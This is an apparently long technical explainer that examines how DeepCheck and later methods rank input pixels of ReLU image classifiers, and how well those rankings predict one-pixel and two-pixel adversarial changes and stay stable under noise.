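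The margin is 1, so dividing 1 by the size of a pixel's coefficient gives the change in that pixel that would tie A and B. Brightening x3 by 0.2 or darkening x2 by 0.25 would produce a tie, and neither change switches a neuron on or off. The margin version of abs therefore ranks x3, the more easily exploited pixel, first, while DeepCheck's version ranks it second.

The problem gets worse if the network changes in a way that doesn't affect its decisions. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth hidden neuron that copies x1 and feeds it, with weight 3, into both logits. Both logits rise by 3x1, so the margin and the softmax probabilities stay the same for every image. But A's coefficients are now (4, 5, −4) and its coi scores are 4, 2.5 and 0, which moves the first pixel to the top of the ranking.

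Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make a general version of this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The term added to every logit can be any function of the image, so it can change each logit's slopes in any way. They conclude that the slopes of a single logit are "meaningless on their own".

Ordinary training doesn't remove this freedom. *How to Probe* (2025) points out that the usual training loss is the same for two final layers that differ by such a shift, and shows that the two layers can give very different importance maps. Binary cross-entropy, a loss computed separately for each class, doesn't have this problem. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same effect in class activation maps, which are heatmaps made from a network's later layers. Shifting the weights on one feature equally for all classes inflates that feature in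 the heatmap but doesn't change the probabilities.

All this shows that a single logit's ranking *can* be arbitrary, not that it is arbitrary in normally trained networks. In practice, saliency maps often pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit may also reflect how typical the image is of its class. The slopes for 3 would then show which changes would make the picture look more like a typical 3. To test this, they trained networks on small colour photographs with an extra term that pushed the logits to reflect typicality. The slopes became more structured and more useful as explanations, but accuracy in the main experiment fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the logits the other way made the slopes worse. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a ranking from one logit reflects real features of 3s but may not show what separates this 3 from an 8.

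Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score because maximising the probability gave poor pictures when they generated images to illustrate a class. The probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. Their choice makes sense for drawing a typical goose, but an explanation of a label should also account for the other classes' scores, because the label depends on how the scores compare.

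Even so, the practice continues in work such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which defines the score to explain as the predicted class's logit.

### Ranking by the margin

Computing co, abs or coi from the margin's coefficients fixes this, because anything added equally to both logits cancels, including the 3x1 above. The coi scores now sum to the margin (−1 + 2 + 0 = 1). DeepCheck's instrumented run already produces coefficients for all ten logits, so the only extra work is subtraction. DeepCheck leaves out the other classes only in its ranking. Its attack-finding part compares the logits with one another because it has to find an image on which another class wins.

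DeepCheck's second network, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, doesn't need the repair. Gopinath and colleagues gave it a single sigmoid output, so the sign of one logit decides the label. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that explanations of such a network already contrast one class with the other.

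With ten classes there are nine margins, and somebody has to choose. To ask why the network didn't label a 3 as an 8, the margin over 8 is the right one. Researchers who want a single ranking against all rivals have several options:

- Cong and colleagues average the coefficients over all the rival classes. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest something very similar, subtracting the average weight over all classes, which gives the same order.
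- *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a method for class activation maps, offers a choice of the average rival, the highest-scoring rival, or a smooth mixture in which high-scoring rivals count for more.
- Taking the slope of the softmax probability also gives a weighted mixture of margins, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) explains.

For the three-pixel network, the slopes of A's probability are about (−0.2, 0.8, −1), which are the margin's coefficients multiplied by 0.197. With more classes, the most likely rival classes get the most weight. The slopes become tiny when the network is nearly certain, but *DiffGradCAM*'s smooth mixture ranks the pixels in the same order without this shrinking.

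A plain average seems least suitable for finding weak points. If a pixel raises the score for 3 relative to 8 but lowers it relative to 5, its coefficients can average to nearly zero, even though it matters in both comparisons. The highest-scoring rival is a better guess, but it isn't always the easiest class to reach, because a slightly lower-scoring rival may have much larger coefficients.

Some evidence suggests that including the rivals helps in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) computed its maps from both the raw logit and the probability, and the logit versions scored worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. But the paper attributes the difference to the probability's more stable gradients, and it tested a relative of Integrated Gradients, so we can infer little from it about how much DeepCheck would gain. Gopinath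 and colleagues report rankings only for the winning logit.

### What counts as zero?

Coi has another weakness, which ranking by the margin doesn't fix. The score multiplies a coefficient by a pixel's value, and that value depends on how brightness is coded. Black could be 0 and white 1, or black could be −1 and white 0. A network can be adapted from the first coding to the second by changing the biases in its first layer, and it will give the same outputs for the same pictures.

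Here are A's coi scores for one picture under three codings:

| Black to white | Pixel values | coi of x1, x2, x3 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2.5, 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0, −0.5, −1 | 0, −2.5, 4 | 2 |
| −1 to 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0, 2 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 3.5. Yet moving from the first coding to the second reverses the ranking completely, and the black pixel goes from last place to first. The co and abs rankings are the same in all three rows. (The third coding halves every coefficient, because it doubles the range of values, but that doesn't affect their order.)

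Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on MNIST. They trained a network on images coded from 0 to 1, then made a second version by adjusting the first-layer biases to suit images coded from −1 to 0. Both versions were 98.3% accurate and gave identical outputs. Their gradient maps were also identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. They then shifted the pixels by amounts that followed a checkerboard pattern and again adjusted the biases to compensate. The checkerboard appeared in the heatmap, although it had no influence on any decision.

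One remedy is to choose a reference image and multiply each coefficient by the pixel's difference from it. If the reference is black, all three rows of the table give 1, 2.5 and 0, whatever number represents black. Kindermans and colleagues similarly found that the uniform shift didn't change Integrated Gradients' attributions with a black baseline, but did with an all-zero one. Even the black baseline failed on the checkerboard, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which no longer matches the original background after an uneven shift.

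Choosing black as the reference assumes that a black pixel carries no information, so black pixels always score zero, even where a gap in the strokes makes the digit a 3 and not an 8. Some researchers end up with a less natural reference without discussing it much. The MNIST experiments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* code the background as −1 and the strokes as 1, so a reference of zero is a mid-grey image.

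DeepCheck's zero point isn't entirely clear. For the picture of a 3, the preprint gives pixel 434 a co of 0.914 and a coi of 1.365, so its value must have been about 1.49. That fits neither a brightness scale from 0 to 1 nor raw MNIST values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the images had been rescaled. The preprint mentions "data normalization" without giving the formula. Many people normalise images by subtracting the average brightness and then dividing by a measure of spread. The subtraction would have made the background negative, giving any background pixel with a negative coefficient a positive coi. But the later conference paper describes background pixels as having value zero, which fits if the rescaling only divided.

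If the background was zero, no background pixel could have a positive coi, whatever the network had learned. The coi ranking would then almost certainly follow the digit's shape, which Gopinath and colleagues observed and took as a sign that the ranking explains the decision. If fewer than 235 pixels have a positive coi, the top 30% must include pixels that score zero or less, and the order of the zeros depends on the sorting program.

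## Do the top-ranked pixels change the decision when they are altered?

Altering a ranking's top pixels to see whether the label changes is a better test than looking at where those pixels lie. Gopinath and colleagues did this for ten MNIST training images, one of each digit. Their small network labels about 92% of images correctly, which is low for MNIST.

The researchers tested each image's pixels one at a time, letting one pixel vary while the other 783 kept their values. They used Z3, a popular constraint solver, to check whether any permitted value would change the label while leaving every hidden neuron in its current on or off state. If so, they called the pixel attackable. They used the solver's results only to check the ranking.

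### How soon does the ranking find an attackable pixel?

All ten images had at least one attackable pixel, and together they had 126, or 1.6% of the 7,840 pixels tested. The image of the digit 7 had 47 and the image of the 5 had 36, while those of the 2, 3 and 6 had one each.

Gopinath and colleagues counted how many pixels they had to try before the first success. Using the coi order, they never needed more than 21. A scan that started in the top-left corner and went row by row needed between 71 and 516. The table gives their counts, plus a column that they didn't report, for trying the pixels in random order:

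| Digit | Attackable pixels | Scan from top left | Random order, expected | abs | co | coi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 30 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 157 | 60 | 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 393 | 119 | 66 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 393 | 254 | 169 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 112 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 393 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
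| 8 | 2 | 211 | 262 | 142 | 86 | 19 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 196 | 169 | 98 | 13 |

The random column comes from a short calculation. In a random order, k attackable pixels split the other 784 − k into k + 1 runs, which all have the same expected length. The first success comes just after the first run, so the expected number of tries is

```
(784 - k)/(k + 1) + 1 = 785/(k + 1)
```

The scan is a weak baseline because it starts in the corner, where MNIST images are blank, and the digits sit in the middle. For the 7, it took 156 tries, while a random order would take about 16. Averaged over the ten images, the scan needs 286 tries, a random order 197 and coi 8.4. The coi ranking still needs far fewer tries than a random order, but comparing it with the scan exaggerates its advantage.

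Random order is also a fairly weak baseline, because it's easy to see where the digit is. An average MNIST digit covers about 150 pixels. For the 2, the 3, the 6 and the 8, all the attackable pixels are in coi's top 39, so they are almost certainly on the strokes. Trying only stroke pixels in random order would take about 76 tries to find an attackable one for each of the first three digits, and about 50 for the 8. Coi took 19, 21, 2 and 19, so its ranking reflects more than where the ink is, at least on these four images. The results don't show this for the other two scores, since co does worse than random stroke order on two of the four images and abs does worse on three.

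Ten images and one network are limited evidence. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the same ten-image experiment in *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks*, a two-page summary of the work, and leave larger networks to future work.

### How many attackable pixels are near the top?

Finding one attackable pixel quickly is easier than finding them all. Adding up the conference paper's counts over the ten images gives these totals, out of 126:

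| | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| abs | 17 | 30 | 71 |
| co | 21 | 31 | 60 |
| coi | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| Expected by chance | 6 | 13 | 38 |

(The preprint's percentages imply counts that differ by one pixel here and there for the 5 and the 7.)

The top 10% of pixels by coi therefore contains 57% of the attackable pixels. It contains all of them for five images, but those images have only nine in total. Gopinath and colleagues overstate this result in their discussion section, where they write that exploring the top 10% helps generate "all possible 1-pixel attacks". Their results section correctly reports that the top 10% contains all the attackable pixels for half of the images and roughly half of them for the rest.

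Oddly, after the first 78 places, coi's ranking is worse than a random order for finding attackable pixels. Going from the top 10% to the top 30% adds 157 pixels per image, or 1,570 in all, and only one of those is attackable. Among the remaining 5,490 pixels, which coi ranks lowest, 53 are attackable.

The likely reason is that several hundred black pixels are tied at zero. A sorting program that leaves ties in their original order would list them from the top row down, and the top rows are mostly blank margin. Gopinath and colleagues don't discuss this, so it's a guess, but it fits the counts.

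The abs score doesn't have this problem. By the top 30% it has nearly caught up with coi, and for the 4 its top 30% contains all six attackable pixels, while coi's contains four. The scan hints at what coi missed. Its first success on the 4 came at position 71, which is in the third row of the image, so that pixel is very probably black.

### Why some agreement is built in

DeepCheck counts a change as a success only if the activation pattern stays the same, so every change it allows is inside the image's linear region. In that region, blackening a pixel lowers the winning logit by exactly its coi score, so a coi ranking orders pixels by the size of that drop. The solver then checks whether a change of this kind can flip the label, so its results should agree with the ranking to some extent.

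The coi ranking and the pixels' actual effect on the decision don't have to agree completely, because coi doesn't account for how the change affects the other nine logits or how soon a neuron would switch. The experiment tests whether those omissions matter much, but it can't test whether the coefficients are a good guide to changes that leave the linear region.

The same reasoning explains why coi does so much better than co. A pixel with a positive coefficient lowers the winning logit only by getting darker, and it can't get darker than black. Coi multiplies the coefficient by the room the pixel has to fall. The one attackable pixel in the 3 ranks 21st by coi, 169th by co and 254th by abs. Its coefficient is nothing special, and it ranks high under coi because it is bright. (Blackening it turns the 3 into an 8.)

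But pixels can also get brighter, and coi has no term for that. In the three-pixel network, with the image (1, 0.5, 0), the third pixel is black and has a coi score of zero. If only x3 varies, the conditions for a successful change are:

```
h1 stays on:      x3 <  2
h2 stays off:     x3 <= 0.25
h3 stays on:      x3 > -0.25
allowed values:   0 <= x3 <= 1
B beats A:        x3 >  0.2
```

Any value above 0.2 and up to 0.25 satisfies all the conditions, so x3 is attackable. Coi still ranks x3 last, below x1, which can't change the label at any permitted value.

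A simple score that handles both directions is each pixel's coefficient in the margin times the distance the pixel can move in the direction that reduces the margin. For this image the score is 0 for x1, 4 × 0.5 = 2 for x2 and 5 × 1 = 5 for x3. The two attackable pixels, x2 and x3, are the ones that score above the margin of 1. In general this score can still be wrong, because a neuron may switch before the pixel has moved far enough. Gopinath and colleagues tested only co, abs and coi.

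Checking x3 didn't require a solver, because when a single pixel varies, each condition is an upper or lower limit on its value. The pixel is attackable if some value satisfies all the limits. DeepCheck's MNIST network has 30 neurons, nine rival classes and two ends of the brightness scale, so there are about 40 limits per pixel and 32,000 per image. A computer can check those in well under a second if the program has kept each neuron's coefficients. The ranking therefore saves work in the single-pixel search mainly because Z3 is slow at solving this easy problem.

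### Pairs of pixels

Ranking can save more work when pixels are altered in pairs, since 784 pixels form about 307,000 pairs. Gopinath and colleagues tried only the 741 pairs among each image's top 39 pixels by coi. Altering the two highest-ranked pixels together changed the label for seven of the ten images. Nine images had a successful pair among their top four pixels, and the remaining image, a 2, had one only within its top 19.

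Any pair that includes a pixel attackable alone succeeds automatically, because the other pixel can keep its value. In five of the seven images, one of the top two pixels was already attackable alone. The pair result therefore adds information about only two of the seven, the 1 and the 9, whose first attackable pixels ranked 6th and 13th. Pairs also add information about the 3 and the 8, where a pair within the top three or four pixels worked, although the first pixels attackable alone ranked 21st and 19th.

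The full counts are better evidence. Of the 2,830 two-pixel changes that worked, 819 used no pixel that was attackable alone. Two high-ranking pixels evidently can change the decision together when neither does so separately, as one would expect when their effects on the margin add up. Gopinath and colleagues didn't try pairs chosen at random or from lower in the list, so we don't know how many successes a worse ranking would have produced.

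### What it means when the solver finds nothing

If the solver finds no solution, no permitted change to the chosen pixels flips the label while every neuron stays in its current state. Gopinath and colleagues say this proves that the network is robust to changes in those pixels, but that claim is too strong because the solver doesn't consider changes that switch a neuron on.

A small adjustment to the three-pixel example shows the gap. Raise the second pixel slightly, so that the image is (1, 0.6, 0). The activation pattern is the same as before, and the network still says A, by 4 to 2.6. For B to win within this pattern, x3 would have to exceed 0.28. But h2 stays off only while x3 is at most 0.2, so there's no solution and x3 counts as not attackable. Now set x3 to 0.3 and run the network:

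```
h1 = 1.9    h2 = 0.2    h3 = 1.0
A = 2*1.9 + 0.2 - 1.0 = 3.0
B = 1.9 + 2*0.2 + 1.0 = 3.3
```

The label changes to B. The neuron that switched on, h2, even makes the change easier because it counts twice as much for B as for A.

The 126 attackable pixels reveal real failures of the network, since the altered images get the wrong label. DeepCheck found no failure of one particular kind for the other 7,714 pixels, but some of them may well be able to change the label. A ranking that put those pixels near the top would have scored lower for it.

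### Words instead of pixels

Gopinath and colleagues concede that coi's lead on MNIST is "a little obvious", given the black backgrounds. They also tried the method on film reviews, which have no background. The network for this task receives each word as 30 numbers, so they ranked words by the sum of those numbers' scores. They then counted how many words they had to replace to reverse the network's decision, choosing the words either by rank or at random.

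Ranking needed fewer replacements than random selection for seven of the eleven reviews. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur about 27% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The sizes of the differences are more encouraging. The average was 6.7 words by rank and 14.4 at random, and on several reviews ranking reduced the number of replacements from more than 20, which is most of the 30 words the network reads, to fewer than ten. The paper also says that coi picked out the words better than co and abs did, but its table compares only ranked with random selection.

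### When neurons may switch

If the same-pattern rule hides many label changes, dropping it should reveal them. Nguyen Duc Anh and colleagues dropped the rule in 2022 with HA4FNN, a method based on DeepCheck that lets neurons switch and replaces the general-purpose solver with a heuristic one. *Information on Doctoral Thesis* (VNU University of Engineering and Technology, 2023) reports that when only one pixel could change, DeepCheck succeeded in 0.7% of cases on average and HA4FNN in 54.3%. It also reports that DeepCheck could take tens of minutes on some images, while HA4FNN took a few seconds at most.

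In DeepCheck's own experiment, every image had an attackable pixel. The gap between that result and 0.7% may be partly due to what counts as a case. Gopinath and colleagues could try all 784 pixels of an image. A method that can try only one pixel per image should be compared with the share of pixels that were attackable, which was 1.6% in their test. The networks also matter, because a more confident network has larger margins, which a single pixel is less likely to overcome.

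The increase to 54.3% suggests that most of the label changes a single pixel can cause are outside the original linear region. The evidence is inconclusive because HA4FNN changed two things at once, and a better solver would have helped even with the pattern held fixed. Still, if the same-pattern rule accounts for even half of the difference, DeepCheck's list of attackable pixels is very incomplete, and we can infer little about one-pixel changes in general from its agreement with the coi ranking.

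### Ranked pixels against random ones

Later work compares ranked and random pixels directly, on more images and without the same-pattern rule. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) uses PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python programs. PyCT runs the network on an image, picks a branch where the run could have gone the other way, and uses a solver to find pixel values that would make it do so. If the label hasn't changed, PyCT repeats these steps from the new image.

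To choose which pixels could vary, Yu and colleagues used SHAP, a scoring method from game theory. SHAP measures how much the output changes when an input joins a group of other inputs, averaged over all possible groups. They took the pixels that contributed most to the predicted label, so their ranking is closer in spirit to coi than to abs. They started with one pixel and, where that failed, went on to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. These are the shares of 100 MNIST images whose label changed at some point:

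| Network | Random pixels | Pixels chosen by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 6% | 53% |
| Larger convolutional network | 3% | 73% |
| Simple recurrent network | 12% | 62% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells | 2% | 60% |

That difference is large and consistent, and it is stronger evidence than ten images on a network that was 92% accurate, because these networks were 96% to 99% accurate. With only a single pixel chosen by SHAP, though, the success rate was between 1% and 4%.

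The comparison has the same weakness as the one with random order on MNIST. About four in five random pixels land on the background, so part of SHAP's advantage may come from just finding the digit. Yu and colleagues didn't compare SHAP with random pixels on the strokes. SHAP also beat random selection in their test on stock prices, by 97% to 61%, but that test has a similar weakness. For each day, the network received four prices and twenty numbers that only marked which day it was, so five out of six random picks would have landed on a marker.

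Success also depends on whether PyCT solves the oldest or the most recent pending branches first. On the simple recurrent network, with SHAP used to choose the pixels in both cases, solving the oldest first changed 62% of the labels, and solving the most recent first changed 9%. On the small convolutional network, solving the most recent first worked better, changing 87% of the labels compared with 53%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the chosen pixels don't matter.

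### Ranking branches instead of pixels

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the branches of the search as well as the pixels. It scores each pending branch using the SHAP values of the neurons involved, and PyCT tries high-scoring branches first. The main test used 100 small colour photographs and a two-layer transformer, a network built on the attention mechanism that language models use. Only one input value could change, and SHAP chose it in both versions of the search. Ranking the branches, rather than taking them in the order they arose, raised the number of changed labels from 56 to 60 and cut the median time by 51%, from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds. Those times exclude the time spent computing SHAP values, which Hong and colleagues didn't log.

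It would be easy to credit the whole improvement to SHAP, but the score has a second ingredient. It also penalises branches that come late in the run, because reaching them means satisfying a long list of earlier conditions. Hong and colleagues varied the balance between the two:

| Branch order | Labels changed, of 100 | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| As they arose | 56 | 467.7 |
| SHAP influence only | 40 | 1,800.1 |
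| Short paths only | 60 | 238.5 |
| Mixture used in the main test | 60 | 230.1 |

Influence alone did much worse than no ranking at all, and its median reflects the half-hour limit. Preferring short paths gave nearly all the benefit without using SHAP to order the branches. Adding influence saved about eight more seconds at the median but changed no more labels. Hong and colleagues say influence alone did poorly because influential branches can be deep in the network, where the solver's problems are long. That seems right, but it means a branch can rank high for its effect on the decision and still be a poor choice to explore.

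These four searches don't test the choice of pixel, because they all used the same one. Another check by Hong and colleagues comes closer. They set the pixel SHAP had chosen to random values, without using a solver, and only 1% to 5% of these attempts changed the label. So even when a highly ranked pixel can change the decision, altering it usually won't do so unless the new value is the right one.

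## How far from the image does the ranking hold, and for which networks?

The size of a change can matter as much as the choice of pixel. In the three-pixel network, darkening x1 a little makes the label A more secure, but darkening it completely makes the label less secure. The other two pixels stay at 0.5 and 0 throughout:

| x1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
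| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Two neurons switch at x1 = 0.5. Below that value h2 is on and h3 is off, so the margin has a different linear expression on each side:

```
x1 above 0.5:   A - B =  -x1 + 4*x2 - 5*x3
x1 below 0.5:   A - B = 2*x1 +   x2 - 3*x3
```

At the original image the coefficient of x1 is −1, so x1 counts against A. But deleting x1, by setting it to 0, lowers the margin from 1 to 0.5, so by that test x1 counts for A. Both results are correct because they concern different changes. The coefficient gives the effect of any change that keeps x1 above 0.5, while deletion takes x1 below 0.5. The coefficient is therefore the right measure for slight noise in the image, though deletion is probably better for measuring what the pixel as a whole contributes to the label.

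The order of the pixels changes too. By absolute coefficient in the margin, they rank x3, x2, x1 when x1 is above 0.5 and x3, x1, x2 when it is below. So x1 and x2 swap ranks between two images with x1 at 0.51 and 0.49, even though the images look the same and get the same label. The swap comes from B's logit, where the coefficient of x1 is 2 above 0.5 and −1 below. DeepCheck's own scores would not show it, because they use only A's logit, where the coefficient of x1 is 1 on both sides.

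### How near is the next region?

The ranking is exact up to the edge of the image's linear region, so the first thing to know is how far away the edge is. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance to the nearest boundary:

```
distance = the smallest value, over all neurons, of
           |weighted sum| / length of the coefficient vector
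```

The length of a coefficient vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. In the three-pixel network, h2 and h3 both have sums of size 0.5 and coefficient vectors of length √6, so the nearest boundary is 0.5/√6, or about 0.2, away.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% accuracy and measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary between linear regions. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. The average would therefore be 0.013 to 0.05 for a network with DeepCheck's 30 hidden neurons, and 0.002 to 0.008 for one with 192. A single grey level is 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

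That is the distance in the worst direction. With 784 pixels, most directions run almost parallel to any one boundary, so the image can usually change more before crossing it. Even in the three-pixel network, x2 can take any value from 0 up to just below 1 without switching a neuron. In DeepCheck's test, one bright pixel in the image of a 3 could be turned black without switching any of the 30 neurons.

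Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions along straight lines through the all-zero image and a training image. The count stayed close to the number of neurons, before and during training. So a line through DeepCheck's input space should cross roughly 30 regions, out of about a billion (2³⁰) possible patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the total number of regions in a randomly initialised network is, on average, at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. This restricts the total for a network with two or three inputs, but not for DeepCheck's, because 30⁷⁸⁴ is far more than 2³⁰.

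Each region also has one neighbour for every neuron that can switch first. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's size. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than other regions. Their results imply that each region of DeepCheck's network has at least ten neighbours. No region can have more than 30, because each neighbour differs from it in the state of one neuron.

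Training seems to move the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, studied 569 breast tumour samples, each described by 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They counted how often neurons switched along straight lines between pairs of samples, in a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Before training, a line between two malignant samples had about 46 switches, and a line between a malignant and a benign sample had about 71. Training reduced the first number by 24% and raised the second by 19%. The first number fell and the second rose in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights.

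In one small dataset without images, a ranking held over a greater distance toward inputs with the same label than toward inputs with another label. If image classifiers behave the same way, a pixel ranking is less useful to anyone who wants to know what would change the decision, because it holds over a shorter distance toward images with a different label.

### How much do the coefficients change?

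When crossing a boundary switches one neuron, the logit's coefficients change by that neuron's own coefficients multiplied by its effect on the logit. The ranking reverses so drastically in the three-pixel network because two of its three neurons switch. In a network with thousands of neurons, a single switch may leave the ranking almost unchanged, so counting boundaries isn't enough to tell how far the ranking holds.

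Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how similar the gradients at two different inputs are in a randomly initialised ReLU network. They assumed that each input turns on half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter of the neurons are on for both. The path formula for coefficients then explains the result. A path that is active for the first input stays active for the second only if all its neurons do, and each has a one-in-two chance. The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves with every layer:

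```
plain network, L layers:                correlation = 1/2^L
network with skip connections:          correlation = (3/4)^L
the same, normalised and rescaled by b: correlation ~ 1/(b * sqrt(L))
```

Three layers give 1/8 and ten give about 0.001. At ten layers, the gradient looks like random noise as the input varies. Skip connections slow the decay by adding a layer's input to its output. These formulas describe untrained networks and pairs of unrelated inputs, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The formulas explain why depth makes coefficients unstable, but we can't use them to calculate how unstable a given trained classifier's coefficients are.

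Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, directly measured how noise changes the gradients of trained classifiers. They added invisible noise, on the scale of one brightness step in 255, to 200 ImageNet photographs and calculated the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

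| Network | Training | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 0.90 |
| Three robust networks | Adversarial | 0.98 to 1.00 |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network. The gradients here are those of the training loss, not of a logit. For the usual loss, this gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients of the margins, so ranking pixels by it is a reasonable substitute for ranking them by margin.

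A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, which is large for an invisible change. Stability also varies widely between networks. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are both transformers, which have no linear regions because they use curved functions in place of ReLUs, but one is much less stable than ResNet-50 and the other much more. So whether a network has exact linear regions doesn't determine how stable its ranking is.

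### Changing the map without changing the label

Deliberate changes to an image should alter its importance map more than random noise does. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for small changes that would alter the map but not the image's label. They used the SqueezeNet network and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and changed each pixel by at most a fixed amount, usually 8 brightness steps.

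Ghorbani and colleagues ran three attacks, each taking up to 300 small steps. One lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, one moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and one pushed importance into a chosen part of the picture. The attacks needed the slope of the map, which is zero inside a region of a ReLU network. So they replaced the ReLU with a smooth function while designing the change, then tested the altered image on the original network.

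As a baseline, they raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 at random. With plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share about 2%. The first two attacks were far more effective than the random noise. The third moved the focus of one map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

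A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one image, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that it does so correctly both before and after the attack. The network is sensitive to different pixels at the two images, just as x1 has opposite effects on either side of 0.5. The mistake is to read the map as a description of all the similar-looking images around it.

Later work found more ways to do this. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce misleading maps under relevance propagation. The training changes the network's weights, so the image needs no alteration. The 2026 paper extends the attacks to models that combine vision and language.

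Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far such an attack can turn a gradient map. Their score is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the maps before and after the attack, so it runs from 0 to 2. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 0.61, or roughly 35 degrees, though the score varied widely between images. A transformer scored 0.11. Jiang and Chen's table shows the same pattern, although the networks, data and type of change all differ.

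### Averaging the coefficients

One remedy is to average the coefficients over many similar images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) does this with random noise:

```
smooth_j = (1/n) * sum of slope_j at n noisy copies of the image
```

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that SmoothGrad's inventors got sharper maps when the noise had a standard deviation of about 10% to 20% of the pixel range. On the three-pixel network, noise of 0.1 changes the average coefficient of x1 in the margin from −1 to −0.94, and noise of 0.2 changes it to −0.54. The average stays negative because most of the noisy copies are on the same side of the boundary as the original image. So SmoothGrad makes the change in coefficients between regions more gradual, but it doesn't show what deleting a pixel would do.

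Sarpong and Commey note that the average estimates the gradient of a different model, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the image. This holds for the signed average but not for averaged absolute values. They also describe a companion method, VarGrad, which computes how much each pixel's slope varies between the copies. Printing this next to a ranking seems useful, since it shows which scores depend on the exact image.

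SmoothGrad needs one run and one backward pass per noisy copy. With 50 copies, that comes to about 800,000 multiplications on DeepCheck's network, which is still very little computation. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the permitted range, so the network has to process images that can't exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes as much as 12.62% of the content of SmoothGrad maps to this effect. The effect should be especially common on MNIST, where half the noisy values of a black pixel are darker than black.

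Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes along a line from a baseline image. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points on the line, requiring 100 backward passes. Whether this handles the reversal depends on the path, which someone has to choose. With a black baseline, it matches coi in the three-pixel network, so x1 still gets −1 in the margin. With a baseline that blackens only x1, the slope is 2 for half of the path and −1 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 1 in x1 gives 0.5, exactly how much the margin falls when x1 is blackened.

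*SmoothGrad* reports that adding noise to integrated gradients made the maps more visually coherent, and that training on noisy images helped further. But a map that looks more coherent isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Training a more stable network

The other remedy is to train the network so that its coefficients change less. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) finds that normally trained networks have regions too small for useful guarantees. It adds a penalty during training for examples close to a boundary of their region or to a change of label, which increases the distance in Hanin and Rolnick's formula for each example.

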